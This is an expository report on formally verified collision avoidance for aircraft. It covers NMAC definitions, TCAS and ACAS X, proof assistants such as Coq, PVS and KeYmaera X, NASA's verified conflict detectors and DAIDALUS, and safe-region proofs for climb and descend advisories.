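# Machine-checked proofs of collision avoidance for aircraft and autonomous vehicles

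## Collisions, avoidance systems and proof assistants

A machine-checked proof of collision avoidance is a mathematical proof, with every step verified by a computer program, that two vehicles never come too close to each other while both move within stated limits. Groups at NASA, Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory have written such proofs for aircraft, and related proofs exist for cars, trains and ground robots. The usual definition of a collision comes from aviation, as do the onboard warning systems that much of this work examines. The programs that check the proofs, called proof assistants, come from logic and computer science. A proof covers every motion its model allows, usually infinitely many, whereas each run of a simulation covers only one.

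### Near mid-air collisions

Analysts call the aircraft whose decisions they are studying the ownship, and the other aircraft the intruder. An intruder is not necessarily at fault, since it may be flying where air traffic control sent it.

The event to avoid is wider than physical contact. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and within 100 ft in altitude at the same moment. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017), in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, write the definition as two separate conditions. Let J(t) be the position of the ownship at time t and K(t) that of the intruder, with x pointing east, y north and z up. Then:

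```
horizontal conflict at t:   √( (Jx(t) − Kx(t))² + (Jy(t) − Ky(t))² )  ≤  500 ft
vertical conflict at t:     | Jz(t) − Kz(t) |  ≤  100 ft
NMAC at t:                  horizontal conflict at t  and  vertical conflict at t
```

Together the two conditions describe a flat cylinder, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft tall, centred on one aircraft. Researchers call it the puck, after the ice hockey puck. An NMAC occurs when the other aircraft enters it.

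An NMAC occurs only when two aircraft are in horizontal and vertical conflict at the same moment. Suppose they fly straight at each other from 10,000 ft apart, closing at 800 ft/s (about 470 knots). They are in horizontal conflict from 11.9 s to 13.1 s. If the intruder starts 400 ft higher and descends at 20 ft/s relative to the ownship, vertical conflict lasts from 15 s to 25 s, after the aircraft have passed, so there is no NMAC. If it descends at 30 ft/s instead, vertical conflict lasts from 10 s to 16.7 s, which includes the entire period of horizontal conflict, so there is an NMAC. Kouskoulas and colleagues first work out when horizontal conflict is possible, then prove that the aircraft are separated in altitude during those intervals.

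The puck lets an analyst treat each aircraft as a point and ignore the shapes of wings and fuselages. It also covers many encounters that are not collisions. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision below one in ten. Their definition counts only distances less than 500 ft and 100 ft, while the formulas above include the boundary, so a proof of "no NMAC" using those formulas is very slightly stronger. Many proofs leave the radius r_p and half-height h_p as symbols, so that the result also holds for the smaller pucks that some researchers propose for small drones.

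### TCAS and ACAS X

Aviation rules have required large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since the 1990s. It tracks nearby aircraft by interrogating their transponders and gives two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory helps the pilot find the other aircraft. A resolution advisory is an instruction about vertical speed, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", and pilots train to obey it at once. In the literature on proofs, "advisory" alone nearly always means a resolution advisory.

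TCAS follows fixed rules, which Katz and colleagues describe in simplified form. The system extends both flight paths in straight lines and alerts if the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance both fall below thresholds. It then projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second pilot delay, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. In that direction, it selects the mildest advisory that achieves the required separation. In their example, the required separation is 400 ft and the direction is down. The candidate advisories range from "limit climb to 500 ft/min" to "descend at 2,500 ft/min", and the system selects a descent at 1,500 ft/min. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both do and their pilots respond.

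The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded a successor to TCAS, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), partly because TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace and its rules are hard to change. ACAS X uses a large table of scores to choose advisories. In the vertical version, each entry corresponds to a combination of five quantities: the altitude difference, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

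The designers compute the scores in advance by optimisation. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities, and they assign a large penalty to an NMAC and a small one to each advisory. An algorithm then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, computing the average future penalty of each action in each state. Suppose, for example, that the penalty is 1,000 points for an NMAC and 1 point for an advisory. If silence leads to an NMAC with probability 5% and a climb with probability 0.1%, silence scores −50 and the climb −2, so the system advises a climb. If the probabilities are 0.05% and 0.01%, silence scores −0.5 and the climb −1.1, so the system stays silent even though an NMAC is five times as likely as with a climb.

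A good score therefore means that the average penalty is low, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Katz and colleagues also point out that in some regions of the table a collision is imminent and the best action is no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending would help any more. The table is also too large for a person to read through. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) counted 29,212,664 regions between the grid points in the version they studied, and judged a direct proof about the whole system intractable. They proved separately where each advisory is safe, then compared the table with the result.

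ACAS X is a family, and its members stand at different stages.

| Variant | Intended use | Advisories | Status in the 2025–26 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Large airliners, in place of TCAS II | Vertical | FAA has approved the standards; EU law has permitted it since March 2025 |
| ACAS Xo | Special operations, such as approaches to close parallel runways | Vertical | Shares the standards of Xa |
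| ACAS Xu, sXu | Larger and smaller unmanned aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | No approval for European airspace as of April 2025 |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and other rotorcraft | Vertical and horizontal | Under development in January 2026 |

Maggard (2023), an FAA engineer, reported in the presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* that nobody had yet applied for approval of ACAS Xa equipment under the FAA's 2020 order. A European Union rule (2025) now lets turbine aeroplanes above 5,700 kg, or with more than 19 passenger seats, carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS II; it took effect on 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists no approval in Europe for any variant other than Xa and Xo. In the United States, Wagner (2026) confirmed the FAA's approval of the Xa standards and described Xr as unfinished in *Midair Collision Involving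 US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA require ACAS X, which is not yet mandatory, on new aircraft and on existing ones that must carry TCAS.

How many airliners fly with ACAS Xa is less clear. According to an opinion piece from the International Federation of Airworthiness, commercial aircraft carry it today, but approval of a standard does not show that they do. The safest conclusion is that Xa and Xo are cleared for service and that TCAS II is still the mandated system they may replace.

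### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, state theorems about them and construct proofs that the software checks. Here is a complete small example in Coq, one of the best-known proof assistants. In it, h is the altitude difference in feet between two aircraft, and v is the rate at which that difference grows.

```
Definition separated (h : R) : Prop := h > 100.

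Theorem stays_separated : forall h v t : R,
  separated h -> v >= 0 -> t >= 0 -> separated (h + v * t).
Proof.
  unfold separated. intros h v t Hh Hv Ht.
  assert (v * t >= 0) by nra.
  lra.
Qed.
```

Under the definition, the aircraft are "separated" when they are more than 100 ft apart in altitude. The theorem covers all real numbers h, v and t. If the aircraft start separated and the gap is not shrinking, they are still separated at every later time t.

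The lines after `Proof` are tactics, commands that each carry out one or more steps of reasoning. `unfold` replaces the word "separated" with its definition, and `intros` names the variables and assumptions. The `assert` line proves that v × t is not negative, using a tactic for arithmetic with products. `lra`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, finishes the proof by adding that fact to h > 100. Without the assumption `v >= 0`, the theorem would be false, and no sequence of tactics would prove it.

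Tactics can be long, complicated programs, and some have bugs. This does little harm in Coq because tactics only build a proof, which a much smaller program, the kernel, then checks in full. KeYmaera X, a prover for moving systems, has the same design. Its core is 1,700 lines of code, according to the *KeYmaera X* page on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems.

### The form of the safety theorem

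The theorems about collision avoidance are much longer than this example, but nearly all of them share one form:

```
for every starting state s that satisfies P,
for every motion that the model allows from s,
and for every time t ≥ 0:
    not (horizontal conflict at t and vertical conflict at t)
```

Results differ in the condition P and the set of allowed motions. (Some also cover motion only up to a fixed time, and those for ground vehicles use a different notion of collision.) If the model lets the intruder turn as well as fly straight, the theorem applies to more real encounters, but fewer starting states are safe against everything the intruder might do, so P has to be stricter. Much of the work in this field is finding a P strict enough to make the theorem provable but loose enough to be useful.

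The motions usually come from a hybrid system, a model that combines discrete decisions with continuous movement. For example, when an aircraft in level flight receives the advisory "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", the advisory is a discrete event. Afterwards the altitude z and vertical speed u change continuously, according to the differential equations z′ = u and u′ = a, where a is the acceleration that the pilot chooses. Jeannin and colleagues assume that the pilot responds within 5 s and accelerates at g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A pilot who takes the full 5 s and uses exactly g/4, about 8 ft/s², needs another 3.1 s to reach the required 25 ft/s (1,500 ft/min), and climbs 39 ft in that time. The aircraft has climbed 100 ft by 10.6 s after the advisory.

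That calculation describes a single pilot, but real pilots may react after two seconds or pull up harder, and the theorem has to hold for all of them. Modellers therefore use non-determinism, which leaves the choice open. In the notation of KeYmaera X, the command `a := *` gives the acceleration an arbitrary value, and a further condition excludes values below g/4 while the aircraft is still climbing too slowly. The model assigns no probabilities, so the proof must cover a one-in-a-million reaction as well as the usual one. Ghorbal, Jeannin and colleagues recommend the same technique in *Hybrid Theorem Proving of Aerospace Systems* for an intruder that might suddenly climb or descend.

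KeYmaera X uses differential dynamic logic for such models, and the safety theorem has the form P → [α] Q. Here α is a program that mixes ordinary commands with differential equations, and the formula means that if P holds at the start, Q holds at the end of every possible run of α. A run may end after any length of time, so the theorem covers every moment of the flight. For aircraft, Q is the absence of an NMAC.

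One more tool appears throughout the subject. A condition such as "for every t ≥ 0, h + vt > 100" is awkward for a computer to test directly, since there are infinitely many values of t. Quantifier elimination is an algorithm that replaces a statement of this kind with an equivalent one that contains no "for all" or "there exists". In this case it gives:

```
h > 100  and  v ≥ 0
```

Two comparisons are now enough to check whether a case is safe. The second fails for h = 600 and v = −10, where the gap shrinks to 100 ft after 50 s. The Coq theorem above proves only that the two comparisons are sufficient for safety. Quantifier elimination also shows that they are necessary, so they reject no safe case.

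Alfred Tarski proved in the mid-twentieth century that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparisons is true. The running time of the methods in common use can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so a statement with a dozen variables may be impractical to decide. Tarski's result also does not cover sines and cosines, which is a serious limitation for aircraft that turn.

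### Choosing a prover

Most of the work uses Coq, PVS, Isabelle/HOL or KeYmaera X. Coq's developers renamed it the Rocq Prover in 2025, but this report keeps the old name when discussing work published before then, as that work uses it. The first three systems can be used for any branch of mathematics, while KeYmaera X is specialised for hybrid systems.

| | Logic | Real analysis and differential equations | Automation |
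|---|---|---|---|
| Coq/Rocq | Higher-order logic with dependent types (types that can mention values) | Libraries for real numbers, derivatives, integrals and trigonometry; users often prove facts about motion themselves | Arithmetic tactics and a mature scripting language |
| PVS | Classical higher-order logic with subtypes such as "non-zero real" | Large NASA library with analysis, vectors and trigonometry | Built-in decision procedures, plus strategies for polynomials and numerical bounds |
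| Isabelle/HOL | Classical higher-order logic with simpler types | Extensive analysis library, including a theory of differential equations | Sledgehammer, which calls external provers and turns their answers into checked proofs |
| KeYmaera X | Differential dynamic logic | Differential equations are part of the language, with rules for reasoning about them unsolved | Proof search, with quantifier elimination by external solvers |

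The Johns Hopkins team is one of the few that have worked on the same problem in two of these systems and published their reasons for changing. Its members had helped to verify ACAS X advisories in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, and moved to Coq for their 2017 work on accelerating aircraft. Kouskoulas and colleagues report that Coq had no concise language for hybrid programs and none of the ready-made rules of differential dynamic logic, so they had to develop their lemmas about vertical motion from scratch, on top of Coq's library of real numbers. But Coq offered well-developed scripting and automation, and the possibility of joining their proofs to later ones about turning flight, which need trigonometric functions.

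One of the team's reasons for choosing Coq is out of date. KeYmaera was between versions at the time, and no release with scripting was available, but KeYmaera X now supports custom tactics. The point about trigonometry still applies. A formula for the path of a turning aircraft contains sines and cosines, and Ghorbal and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide all statements about such functions. A user of KeYmaera X normally avoids the formula. One technique replaces sin θ and cos θ with two extra variables that have their own differential equations, then looks for a quantity that stays constant along the path. A user of Coq, PVS or Isabelle/HOL can keep the sines and cosines and reason about them with library theorems, but must do more of the proof by hand.

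When choosing a tool for a new project, the kind of motion is a better guide than the tools' general reputation. KeYmaera X is a close fit for a controller that repeatedly picks an acceleration, with positions that are polynomials in time, and the model may take less than a page. A general-purpose system is the more natural choice if the argument is mainly geometry, about circles, tangents and arrival times. Existing libraries can also affect the choice. Researchers have already used PVS to formalise the advisory logic of TCAS II and to verify conflict detectors for polynomial trajectories, so a new project on either subject could start from their definitions and lemmas.

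## Proving a conflict detector correct for straight flight

In the simplest motion model, both aircraft hold their course and speed. Each starting state then has only one possible future, and a short calculation shows whether that future is safe. A conflict detector is software that does this calculation. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center have been proving theorems about conflict detectors in PVS since about 2000.

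Most of their work concerns a wider separation than the one that defines an NMAC. Controllers typically keep aircraft 5 nautical miles (nmi) apart horizontally or 1,000 ft apart in altitude. The intruder's protected zone is a flat cylinder centered on it, with the horizontal distance as its radius D and the vertical distance as its half-height H. The aircraft lose separation when the ownship enters this zone. In this work, a conflict is a loss of separation that the motion model predicts within a lookahead time T, usually five minutes.

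### Entry and exit times

Only relative motion matters. Let s be the ownship's horizontal position minus the intruder's, and v the ownship's horizontal velocity minus the intruder's. Seen from the intruder, the ownship moves along the line s + tv, and the aircraft are too close horizontally whenever that point is less than D from the origin. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in t:

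```
|s + tv| < D
|v|² t² + 2 (s·v) t + |s|² − D² < 0          where s·v = sx vx + sy vy
```

If v is not zero, the left-hand side is a parabola that opens upwards. The inequality therefore holds between its two roots, if it has two. The smaller root is the entry time and the larger one the exit time:

```
Δ     = (s·v)² − |v|² (|s|² − D²)
entry = ( −s·v − √Δ ) / |v|²
exit  = ( −s·v + √Δ ) / |v|²
```

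Suppose the ownship is 8 nmi east and 3 nmi north of the intruder and flies west at 240 knots, while the intruder flies east at 240 knots. Then s = (8, 3), v = (−480, 0) and, with D = 5:

```
s·v = −3,840      |v|² = 230,400      |s|² − D² = 73 − 25 = 48
Δ     = 3,840² − 230,400 × 48 = 1,920²
entry = (3,840 − 1,920) / 230,400 = 1/120 h = 30 s
exit  = (3,840 + 1,920) / 230,400 = 1/40 h  = 90 s
```

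The aircraft are closest after 60 s, when they are 3 nmi apart. A conflict, like an NMAC, also requires them to be too close in altitude at the same moment, so a full detector computes a second time interval for altitude and takes the overlap of the two.

We can tell whether a horizontal conflict exists without computing the roots. In *State-Based Implicit Coordination and Applications*, Narkawicz and Muñoz (2011) prove that, with no limit on the lookahead time, aircraft starting at least D apart are in conflict exactly when s·v < 0 and Δ > 0. The first condition means that the aircraft are getting closer, and the second means that the ownship's line passes less than D from the intruder. As in quantifier elimination, the variable t no longer appears.

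### Missed alerts and false alerts

A detector needs two theorems:

```
Soundness:     if there is a conflict, the detector reports one.     (no missed alerts)
Completeness:  if the detector reports a conflict, there is one.     (no false alerts)
```

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. *Formal Verification of Air Traffic Conflict Prevention Bands Algorithms* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dowek, 2010), which calls soundness "correctness", points out that a program that always answers "conflict" is sound and one that never does is complete. A program with both properties agrees with the definition of conflict in every case, so a single wrong answer makes one of the theorems false. Plausible tests that work nearly everywhere else fail in the following cases, all with D = 5 nmi.

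| Situation | s (nmi) | v (knots) | Right answer | Faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same velocity, already too close | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | Conflict | "s·v < 0 and Δ > 0" misses it |
| Same velocity, far enough apart | (8, 3) | (0, 0) | No conflict | The formulas for the roots divide by zero |
| Path tangent to the protected zone | (8, 5) | (−480, 0) | No conflict | "Δ ≥ 0" gives a false alert |
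| Aircraft have already passed | (−8, 3) | (−480, 0) | No conflict | "Δ > 0" alone gives a false alert, as the roots are −90 s and −30 s |

Two aircraft have zero relative velocity whenever they fly side by side at the same speed. Whether they are in conflict then depends only on how far apart they are now. PVS requires a proof that every divisor is non-zero, so its users have to treat this case separately.

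On a tangent path, the aircraft's closest approach is exactly 5 nmi. Langley's definition of a conflict excludes that distance, so the path is not a conflict. Under a definition with "at most D", like that of an NMAC, it would be a conflict and the test Δ > 0 would miss it. The case matters in practice because some algorithms for resolving conflicts are designed to produce tangent paths.

### When the paths are not straight

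A detector that is correct for straight flight can still give too little warning if the intruder turns. In *Formal Verification of Conflict Detection Algorithms*, Butler, Carreño and colleagues (2001) studied this problem in AILS, an alerting system for landings on closely spaced parallel runways. Engineers had simulated AILS extensively and flown it on a Boeing 757 without finding a major flaw. The team translated the system's FORTRAN code into PVS almost line by line. In their model, the threatened aircraft flies straight, while the intruder keeps a constant speed but may bank by up to 35° in either direction at any time.

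The team first tried to prove that an alarm comes at least 19 s before any conflict, since 19 s was the algorithm's lookahead time, but they found a path that brings the aircraft within 10.5 s of a conflict with no alarm. They then proved that an alarm always comes at least 10 s before a conflict. Pilots in simulations took about 2 s on average to react, so 10 s may well be enough, but it is only about half the lookahead time. The team also proved that AILS can raise false alarms. The proofs ignore altitude and measurement error and take standard facts about sines, cosines and derivatives as axioms.

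A detector can check curved paths directly if they are known in advance. In *Formal Verification of Conflict Detection Algorithms for Arbitrary Trajectories*, Narkawicz and Muñoz use Bernstein polynomials to rewrite a polynomial so that its coefficients bound its values over a chosen interval. The first and last coefficients are the exact values at the two ends. The squared distance from the straight-line example illustrates the method. There is a conflict if the squared distance falls below D² = 25.

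| Interval | Bernstein coefficients | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 s | 73, 51.7, 37.4 | All are above 25, so there is no conflict |
| 0 to 120 s | 73, −55, 73 | Undecided, so split the interval in half |
| 0 to 60 s | 73, 9, 9 | The value at 60 s is 9, so there is a conflict |

The same procedure works for any polynomial path. For a turn, the algorithm replaces sines and cosines with polynomials and widens its margins by a proved bound on the error. In one example, two aircraft on cubic curves start 5.4 nmi and 1,299 ft apart. The detector finds that they lose separation about 70 s later, when they are 4.999 nmi and 999.92 ft apart. A simulation that checks the positions every few seconds could easily miss the start of such a conflict.

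The method gives a third answer, "unknown", when it reaches a preset limit on splitting the interval. The two theorems cover only the answers "no conflict" and "loss of separation at this point", so a program that always answered "unknown" would satisfy both. To avoid missed alerts, a user has to treat "unknown" as a possible conflict.

### Resolving a conflict

KB3D, another Langley algorithm, computes new velocities for the ownship that avoid a conflict. Each solution changes only one of heading, ground speed and vertical speed, which makes it easy to fly, and produces a path that just touches the protected zone. *Formal Verification of an Optimal Air Traffic Conflict Resolution and Recovery Algorithm*, by Galdino, Muñoz and Ayala-Rincón, presents a two-dimensional version, KB2D, that changes heading and ground speed together.

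Seen from above, two tangents run from the ownship's relative position to the edge of the protected zone, one on each side. KB2D projects the current relative velocity perpendicularly onto one of them, which gives the smallest velocity change that puts the ownship on that tangent. For the example above, the nearer tangent gives a relative velocity of (−447, 122) knots. Adding the intruder's velocity gives (−207, 122) knots for the ownship, a right turn of about 31° at an unchanged 240 knots. The aircraft then pass exactly 5 nmi apart.

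Galdino and colleagues prove in PVS that every solution KB2D returns avoids the conflict and is the smallest change among those on the same tangent. A companion function brings the ownship back to its original route in time to reach a chosen point on schedule. The development has 37 lemmas and 800 lines of specification. The development assumes that aircraft change velocity instantly, which the authors call unrealistic. At 3° per second, the 31° turn in the example takes 10 s, a third of the time left before the aircraft lose separation.

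Both aircraft may also manoeuvre at once, each assuming that the other will fly straight. If the intruder in the example does the same calculation, it turns right by 31° and the aircraft pass 6.6 nmi apart. If it instead takes the other tangent, by turning left through 113°, they pass 3 nmi apart, no better than if neither had turned, although either manoeuvre would be safe alone. KB2D avoids this because both aircraft choose the same side from position and velocity data alone, without negotiating. Langley's researchers call this implicit coordination.

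Narkawicz and Muñoz later found a general way to prove it. Let a be the relative velocity if only the ownship manoeuvres, b if only the intruder does, and c if both do. Then:

```
c = a + b − v
```

The relative velocities that lead to a conflict form a cone between the two tangents, so the sum of any two of them also leads to a conflict. Suppose that c leads to a conflict. The original velocity v does too, so their sum c + v, which equals a + b, would as well. To prove that c is free of conflict, it is therefore enough to show that a + b always is. This holds, for instance, if both a and b lie on or beyond the same tangent.

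The argument doesn't depend on how an algorithm finds its manoeuvre. Products from different manufacturers can therefore work safely together without a mandated common algorithm, as long as each obeys the same geometric rule. But coordination has to be proved for each pair of algorithms. Narkawicz and Muñoz show that the published method Modified Voltage Potential is coordinated with two other algorithms but not with itself, if the aim is to remove the conflict at once. These proofs belong to ACCoRD (Airborne Coordinated Resolution and Detection), Langley's PVS framework for aircraft separation.

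### How proofs changed the prevention bands

A display can show the pilot which manoeuvres to avoid instead of recommending one. Prevention bands colour each possible track angle (direction over the ground), ground speed or vertical speed red if it leads to a conflict and green otherwise. In the example, the ownship is flying a track of 270°, and the red band runs from 157° to 301°. Both ends of the band correspond to tangent paths.

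*How Formal Methods Impels Discovery* describes how Butler, Hagen and colleagues developed an algorithm for such bands. They began in February 2008, with the simple fallback of running Langley's proved detector, CD3D, at every 0.1° around the compass. Computing the edges of the bands directly would be faster, but their first attempt led to a fourth-degree polynomial in the sine of the track angle, whose solutions would have been very hard to verify. A colleague who had worked on KB3D advised them to put off trigonometry for as long as possible. They solved for the velocity vector first and converted it to an angle only at the end, which made the problem manageable.

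The proof also determined how the algorithm colours the bands. For each track angle, the team defined a number Ω that is negative exactly when the angle leads to a conflict. They proved that Ω varies continuously with the angle, so it can change sign only where it is zero. If the algorithm finds every zero, each interval between neighbouring zeros has a single colour, which the algorithm can determine by running CD3D at the midpoint. If it misses a zero, part of a band can have the wrong colour.

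The team published the algorithm in 2009, expecting the full proof to be a follow-up. Its functions for finding the edges had passed more than 10,000 tests without an error, but the proof showed that they missed some edges in rare cases, so a red region could appear green. The team corrected the functions and completed the three-dimensional proof in December 2009, almost two years after starting.

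Combining the bands for several intruders caused different problems. The original Java program for this had 400 lines and many special cases, and it left unclear whether the endpoint of a band belonged to that band or to the next. To prove it correct, the team rewrote it using unions and differences of sets, and they could describe the new version in a paragraph. This history comes from the team that wrote the proofs, and it includes no comparison with a team that relied on more testing. Still, the missed edges are a specific safety error that many tests had failed to find.

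### DAIDALUS and the "well clear" volume

US flight rules require pilots to look out for other aircraft and pass "well clear" of them. A pilot in the cockpit judges this by eye, but the remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft depends on software, which needs a formula. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, give one in their description of Langley's software for keeping unmanned aircraft clear of other traffic. With its default settings in 2015, two aircraft are not well clear when both of these conditions hold:

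```
horizontal:  |s| ≤ 4,000 ft   or   ( miss distance ≤ 4,000 ft  and  0 ≤ τmod ≤ 35 s )
vertical:    altitude difference ≤ 450 ft

where  τmod = ( |s|² − (4,000 ft)² ) / ( −s·v )   if s·v < 0,  and −1 otherwise
```

The miss distance is the horizontal distance at closest approach if neither aircraft turns. τmod, a quantity from TCAS II, is a rough estimate of the time left until closest approach. Using τmod makes the volume grow with closing speed. Two aircraft approaching head-on at the same altitude, with a closing speed of 480 knots, stop being well clear at 4.8 nmi, about 36 s before they would meet. At a closing speed of 60 knots, the distance is 1.0 nmi. The aircraft in the earlier example pass 3 nmi apart, so they stay well clear, even though they are in conflict under the 5 nmi standard.

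Many other formulas would have looked as reasonable. While a panel of US agencies and researchers was comparing candidates, Langley's group wrote down properties that any definition should have and used PVS to prove or disprove that candidates had them. Dutle (2024), in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, lists four such properties that several variants of the chosen definition satisfy.

| Property | Exact meaning | What it means to a pilot |
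|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Both aircraft compute the same status | Neither aircraft carries more of the burden |
| Local convexity | If neither aircraft manoeuvres, there is at most one interval of violation | An alert does not vanish and reappear |
| Convergence | If neither manoeuvres, that interval includes the closest approach | An alert does not vanish while the aircraft are still getting closer |
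| Extensibility | Smaller thresholds give a volume inside the larger one | Alerts escalate in order of severity |

Local convexity ruled out τ, the estimate of remaining time used in early versions of TCAS. τ is the distance between the aircraft divided by the speed at which that distance shrinks. When two aircraft are about to pass each other, the distance hardly shrinks, so τ rises sharply even though little time remains. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues give an example in *A Family of Well-Clear Boundary Models for the Integration of UAS*, with thresholds of 30 s and 1 nmi and aircraft that pass just under 1 nmi apart. The aircraft are in violation at 91 s, well clear 7 s later because τ has risen above 30 s, and in violation again after another 7 s because they are within 1 nmi. A pilot would see the alert disappear just before the closest approach. This cannot happen with τmod, whatever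 the thresholds.

The property also simplifies the detector. DAIDALUS returns a single interval from t_in to t_out, which could not always be correct if two separate violations were possible. The group proved in PVS that, for every time t within the lookahead period, the aircraft are in violation at t exactly when t lies in that interval. This theorem establishes both soundness and completeness, again assuming straight flight and accurate position data.

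DAIDALUS also computes bands of manoeuvres, but it models turns more realistically than the earlier algorithm. The ownship turns at a set rate, by default 3° per second, instead of changing direction instantly. Like the fallback of 2008, DAIDALUS steps through the possible tracks, by default 1° apart. When every available manoeuvre leads to a violation, it looks for those that restore well-clear status soonest. Dutle gives two theorems about this guidance. The first is that if DAIDALUS marks a manoeuvre as free of conflict, no conflict will occur along that path within the lookahead time. The second is that an alert occurs if and only if the bands to avoid include the ownship's current path, so the pilot never gets a warning while the display shows the present course as safe.

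Proofs have affected the standard as well as the software. *Formal Analysis of Extended Well-Clear Boundaries for Unmanned Aircraft* (Muñoz and Narkawicz, 2016) explained and corrected unexpected behaviour in the alerting logic, and RTCA, the US organisation that writes technical standards for aviation electronics, adopted the resulting recommendation. RTCA's standard for systems that detect and avoid other traffic, DO-365, includes DAIDALUS in Appendix G as the reference implementation, a working example of the requirements. NASA's documentation for DAIDALUS version 2 also covers the revised standard, DO-365A.

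In *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle report additions to the software since the 2015 description that handle inaccurate sensor data and allow the well-clear volume to change. According to Dutle, DAIDALUS was part of systems in use by November 2024, including the US Navy's Guardian. NASA distributes the Java and C++ versions under an open-source licence, and in 2025 DAIDALUS won an Excellence in Technology Transfer Award. The PVS theorems are about exact real numbers, but those programs calculate with rounded ones, so showing that the code matches the proofs requires separate evidence.

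## Proving which climb and descend advice is safe

A pilot can obey the advisory "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" in infinitely many ways, so a safety proof must cover infinitely many futures from each starting state, rather than the single future of straight flight. Jeannin and colleagues worked out a set of starting states for the advisory, which they call its safe region, and proved in KeYmaera X that every one of these futures avoids a near mid-air collision (NMAC) if the aircraft start in that region.

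In the models, the ownship's vertical speed can vary, but the intruder's vertical speed and the relative horizontal velocity of the two aircraft stay constant. Each advisory has a target vertical speed vlo and a sign w, which is +1 if the pilot must keep the ownship's vertical speed at or above vlo and −1 if the pilot must keep it at or below vlo.

| Advisory | w | vlo (ft/min) | Least acceleration | Longest pilot delay |
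|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | +1 | +1,500 | g/4 | 5 s |
| Do not climb | −1 | 0 | g/4 | 5 s |
| Do not descend faster than 2,000 ft/min | +1 | −2,000 | g/4 | 5 s |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | +1 | +2,500 | g/3 | 3 s |

Sixteen ACAS X advisories fit this pattern. The exceptions are "clear of conflict", which requires no action, and a level-off instruction for encounters with several intruders. Because w and vlo are symbols in the proof, one theorem covers all sixteen and would cover a new advisory of the same kind.

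### The model line by line

The first model assumes that the aircraft fly head-on and that the pilot reacts at once. Let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, h the intruder's height above the ownship, and rv the closing speed. The ownship's vertical speed minus the intruder's is v, so for a level intruder v is simply the ownship's own vertical speed. In differential dynamic logic, the model and its safety theorem form one formula:

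```
1   rp ≥ 0 ∧ hp > 0 ∧ rv ≥ 0 ∧ alo > 0 ∧ (w = −1 ∨ w = 1) ∧ L(r, h, v, w, vlo)
2   →  [ ( ( ?true
3          ∪ (w := −1 ∪ w := 1);  vlo := *;  ?L(r, h, v, w, vlo);  advisory := (w, vlo) );
4        a := *;
5        { r′ = −rv,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a   &   w·v ≥ w·vlo  ∨  w·a ≥ alo }
6      )* ]   ( |r| > rp  ∨  |h| > hp )
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | At the start, the constants have sensible values and the intruder is in the safe region L of the current advisory. |
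| 2 | The system may keep the current advisory. A question mark introduces a test, which discards every run that fails it, and `?true` never fails. |
| 3 | Alternatively (`∪`), the system picks any direction and any target speed, as long as the new advisory passes the test L. |
| 4 | The pilot picks any vertical acceleration. |
| 5 | The aircraft move according to the differential equations, but only while the condition after `&` holds: the ownship has reached the target speed, or is accelerating towards it at alo or more. |
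| 6 | The star repeats lines 2 to 5 any number of times. Afterwards, the aircraft are not in an NMAC. |

Motion on line 5 may stop at any moment. The loop then returns to line 2, where the system can keep its advisory, and the pilot can pick a new acceleration on line 4. The theorem therefore covers a pilot who changes acceleration many times while following a single advisory.

The model doesn't include the ACAS X table of scores. Line 3 allows every advisory that passes the test, so the theorem applies to any system that gives only such advice, however it chooses. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which uses this model as a case study in changing proved models safely, stresses the importance of the definition of L. If L were false everywhere, the theorem would still be true, but it would be useless.

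### The nominal trajectory and the implicit region

To define L for a climb advisory, Jeannin and colleagues consider the pilot who does the least that the advisory requires. This pilot accelerates upwards at exactly alo until reaching vlo, then holds that speed. Seen from the intruder, the ownship's path is a parabola followed by a straight line, which they call the nominal trajectory. After t seconds the ownship has covered a horizontal distance rn and gained a height hn:

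```
rn = rv·t

hn = (alo/2)·t² + v·t                    while  t < (vlo − v)/alo
hn = vlo·t − (vlo − v)² / (2·alo)        afterwards
```

Every other obedient pilot flies on or above this path. The intruder is therefore safe if, throughout the time when the aircraft overlap horizontally, it is below the puck of an ownship on the nominal trajectory:

```
for every t ≥ 0:    |r − rn| > rp    or    h < hn − hp
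```

This is the implicit formulation of the safe region. Descend advisories have the same condition with up and down exchanged.

The safety proof uses L as a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. At t = 0, L implies that no NMAC is occurring now. L stays true because, after the pilot has obeyed the advisory for a while, the ownship is at least as high as on the nominal trajectory and climbing at least as fast. A new nominal trajectory from its current position therefore never falls below the old one.

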